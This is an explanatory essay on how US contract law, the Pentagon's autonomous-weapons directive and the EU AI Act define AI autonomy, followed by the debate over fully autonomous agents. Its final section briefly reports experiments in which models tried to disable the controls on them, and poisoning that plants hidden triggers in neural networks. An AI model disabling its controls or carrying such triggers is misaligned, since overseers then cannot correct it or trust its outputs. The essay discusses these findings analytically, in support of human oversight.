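Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts their users connect. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month.

Suppose Maya asks her Dot to buy one water filter for her refrigerator. It orders ten filters for a different model, and the shop's software accepts the order. Maya finds out when the shipping notice arrives.

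The contract probably binds Maya. Her Dot placed the order without review, so it fits the definition of an electronic agent, and the Act attributes its order to her. The sale is between Maya and the shop, and OpenAI, which supplied the tool, is not a party to it. Maya would be in much the same position if the Dot had asked for approval and she had tapped "yes" without reading the order.

She might have been better off with a human assistant, because an employer can sometimes refuse a purchase that an assistant made without authority, unless the employer gave the seller reason to think the assistant had authority. A court might extend that reasoning to a language model that ignored its instructions, but the comments about tools support the opposite result.

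Section 10 of the Act has rules on errors, and they depend heavily on who made the mistake:

| What went wrong | Can Maya cancel? |
|---|---|
| Maya typed 10 instead of 1 on the shop's automated website, which gave her no chance to correct it | Yes, if she tells the shop promptly, returns the filters and has not benefited from them |
| She made the same mistake, but the website showed a confirmation screen | Only under the ordinary law of mistake |
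| She typed 10 instead of 1 in her message to the Dot | Probably only under the ordinary law of mistake, because the Dot is her own agent, not the shop's |
| Her Dot turned 1 into 10 | Only under the ordinary law of mistake |
| She and the shop had agreed on a check that would have caught the error, and only the shop skipped it | Yes |

The right to cancel in the first row covers mistakes by individuals. According to the comments, a mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error". The last row covers such errors if the parties had agreed on a check, and ordinary law covers them otherwise. Ordinary law generally lets a mistaken buyer cancel the deal only if the buyer did not bear the risk of the mistake and either the seller had reason to know of it or enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. An order for 10,000 filters to an apartment should make a shop suspicious, but an order for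 ten probably wouldn't. Maya therefore depends on the shop's returns policy and on whatever OpenAI promises its subscribers. Most online purchases in the EU come with a 14-day right to withdraw, so a consumer there would have an easier time.

The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add confirmation screens, which give a person a second look at the order. But a Dot can click through the screen by itself, so Maya still hasn't seen the order even though the seller added the screen. For her to get that second look, the Dot would have to ask her before paying.

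These rules also apply to automated sellers. When Claudius priced tungsten cubes below cost, the error came from the shop's own system, so the shop would have had no special right to cancel the sales.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

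A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator selects a column of tanks and a missile attacks it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the missile to an area to attack any tank of a given model, the missile is autonomous, even though a person chose the model, the area and the time.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target without help, as long as an operator decides what to attack. A "fire and forget" missile also counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when its seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon.

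The directive also has a category for *operator-supervised* autonomous weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage. They are still autonomous because they can select and attack a target without further input. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, and that the same term can mean different things for different weapons.

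Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where to activate a weapon and for how long. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

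Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks that are very fast or involve many missiles at once. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 definitions may be out of date. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service,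 2026).

Critics disagree about what an update should change. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should treat the software that finds and processes targets as a weapon system itself. Under the 2023 text, a weapon can be semi-autonomous when software proposes every target and an operator merely accepts each one. The definition doesn't depend on how long the operator has to decide or what other information is available.

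A separate dispute concerns the companies that supply the AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The White House's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Commanders would still be able to intervene.

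### The EU's "varying levels of autonomy"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and the ability to operate without human intervention. The Act does not cover military systems.

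"Some degree" is a low threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret it as excluding only systems that depend on full manual involvement. A system qualifies if it generates a result that no person has specified exactly, even if a person supplies every input and checks every result. For example, a recruiter might upload each résumé to a program that scores it, then read the score and decide whom to interview. The program meets the AI Act's autonomy requirement, although it is supervised software in the sense used here.

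The requirement that a system *infer* how to produce its outputs excludes much more. The guidelines exclude basic data processing and simple predictions, such as estimating a customer's wait for support by averaging past waiting times. They also exclude traditional chess programs that search through possible moves and score positions by a formula people wrote. Such a program falls outside the definition even though it can play a whole game without human input and so runs with less human involvement than the résumé scorer. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the definition.

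Human oversight is a separate duty that applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system. The system must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

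The oversight duty was due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as elevators, the agreed date is August 2, 2028.

### A thermostat under each law

An ordinary thermostat runs for years without human intervention, but none of the three laws covers it. A small change could bring it under any of them:

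| Law | What no person does | Ordinary thermostat | Version the law would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | review the transaction | outside, because it makes no transactions | one that orders heating oil when the tank is low |
| Directive 3000.09 | select the target after activation | outside, because it isn't a weapon | a heat sensor that fires a gun |
| EU AI Act | determine the output exactly | outside, because people wrote its whole rule | one that learns the residents' habits and sets its own schedule |

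The oil-ordering thermostat needs nothing more intelligent than a second switch. If its gauge sticks and it orders oil for a full tank, its owner is in the same position as Maya. The heat-triggered gun would be an autonomous weapon even though it learns nothing and follows a single rule. A land mine is about as simple and also goes off without anyone selecting the victim, but the Department of Defense directive explicitly excludes mines. The thermostat would need to be more sophisticated only to count as an AI system under the AI Act, and even one that averages last week's settings might not qualify.

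Dot can also meet one law's definition but not another's. If Maya sets it to ask before every purchase, it may no longer act as an electronic agent when it buys, because she reviews each transaction. It is still an AI system under EU law, because it generates the proposals she reviews.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous AI?

None of these laws prohibits full autonomy in general. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (February 2025) that developers should stop short of it. They rank agents by how much the model controls, from processing text inside a program with fixed steps to writing and running new code. Their main argument is that giving a system more control gives it more ways to harm people. A faulty email draft does no harm until someone sends it, but an agent with access to the account can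 send it itself.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the alarm against other warning systems and found no attack. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to remain semi-autonomous, with people keeping some control.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but defines full autonomy differently. Its scale has three levels: an AI achieves set objectives, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. Fully autonomous AI is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that runs its own code with every approval switched off is close to the top of Mitchell's scale, but it isn't fully autonomous on this one as long as it pursues its user's goal.

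Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments of uneven strength. The most relevant ones concern systems that escape correction. They cite 2024 experiments in which advanced models, strongly urged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. They also cite studies in which fewer than 50 corrupted training examples made a neural network misbehave only in chosen situations. Ordinary tests could easily miss such a flaw. A model's written reasoning may not reveal it either, because models sometimes leave out what influenced their answers.

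Other arguments, including those about social bias and job losses, apply just as well to AI that people supervise closely. Adewumi and colleagues also point to a count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 after ChatGPT's release. But by then far more people were using AI, and journalists were paying it more attention. The count also doesn't separate autonomous systems from other AI systems.

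Supporters of greater autonomy reply that people slow AI down. Adewumi and colleagues answer that removing people would deny them a meaningful role. That may be true, but it doesn't rebut the claim about speed. The Pentagon's exception for defense against missile attacks shows that officials accept this claim when seconds matter. However, a defensive gun only has to select targets quickly, without developing its own objectives.

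Human checking is also time-consuming. If each check takes 15 seconds, an agent that performs 1,000 actions a day needs more than four hours of a person's time. This is a good reason to check only the actions that could do serious damage, but a weaker reason to check nothing, since those actions may be rare.

A third reply is that machines can be safer than the people they replace. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities. The company still has remote staff and can suspend the service, so its record supports removing the driver but not everyone else. In 2022, the philosopher Riesen made a similar case for weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws the weapons would follow or how anyone would confirm that they were reliable. The second objection is harder to answer, because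 a test would have to resemble a real battle against an enemy trying to fool the weapon.

Developers also use safety measures that don't depend on a person watching the system. Adewumi and colleagues mention that more than 100 outside experts tested OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release, and that Anthropic reported a 95% reduction in harmful outputs from training a model on written principles. They welcome such measures but correctly say that these can't guarantee safety. Human oversight can't guarantee it either.

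The most serious objection to relying on human oversight is that people are often bad at it. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, let through most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a classifier caught far more. Adewumi and colleagues cite research in which students and consumers accepted AI recommendations without checking them, and conclude that AI needs human oversight. But human overseers might be just as trusting. Adewumi and colleagues leave it to developers and others involved to decide what responsible oversight requires in each case.

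The false alarm of 1980 suggests that people who check a system's output need information from another source. The people who checked that alarm had independent information from other warning systems. A person approving an agent's fiftieth command of the day usually has only the agent's own explanation of what the command is for.
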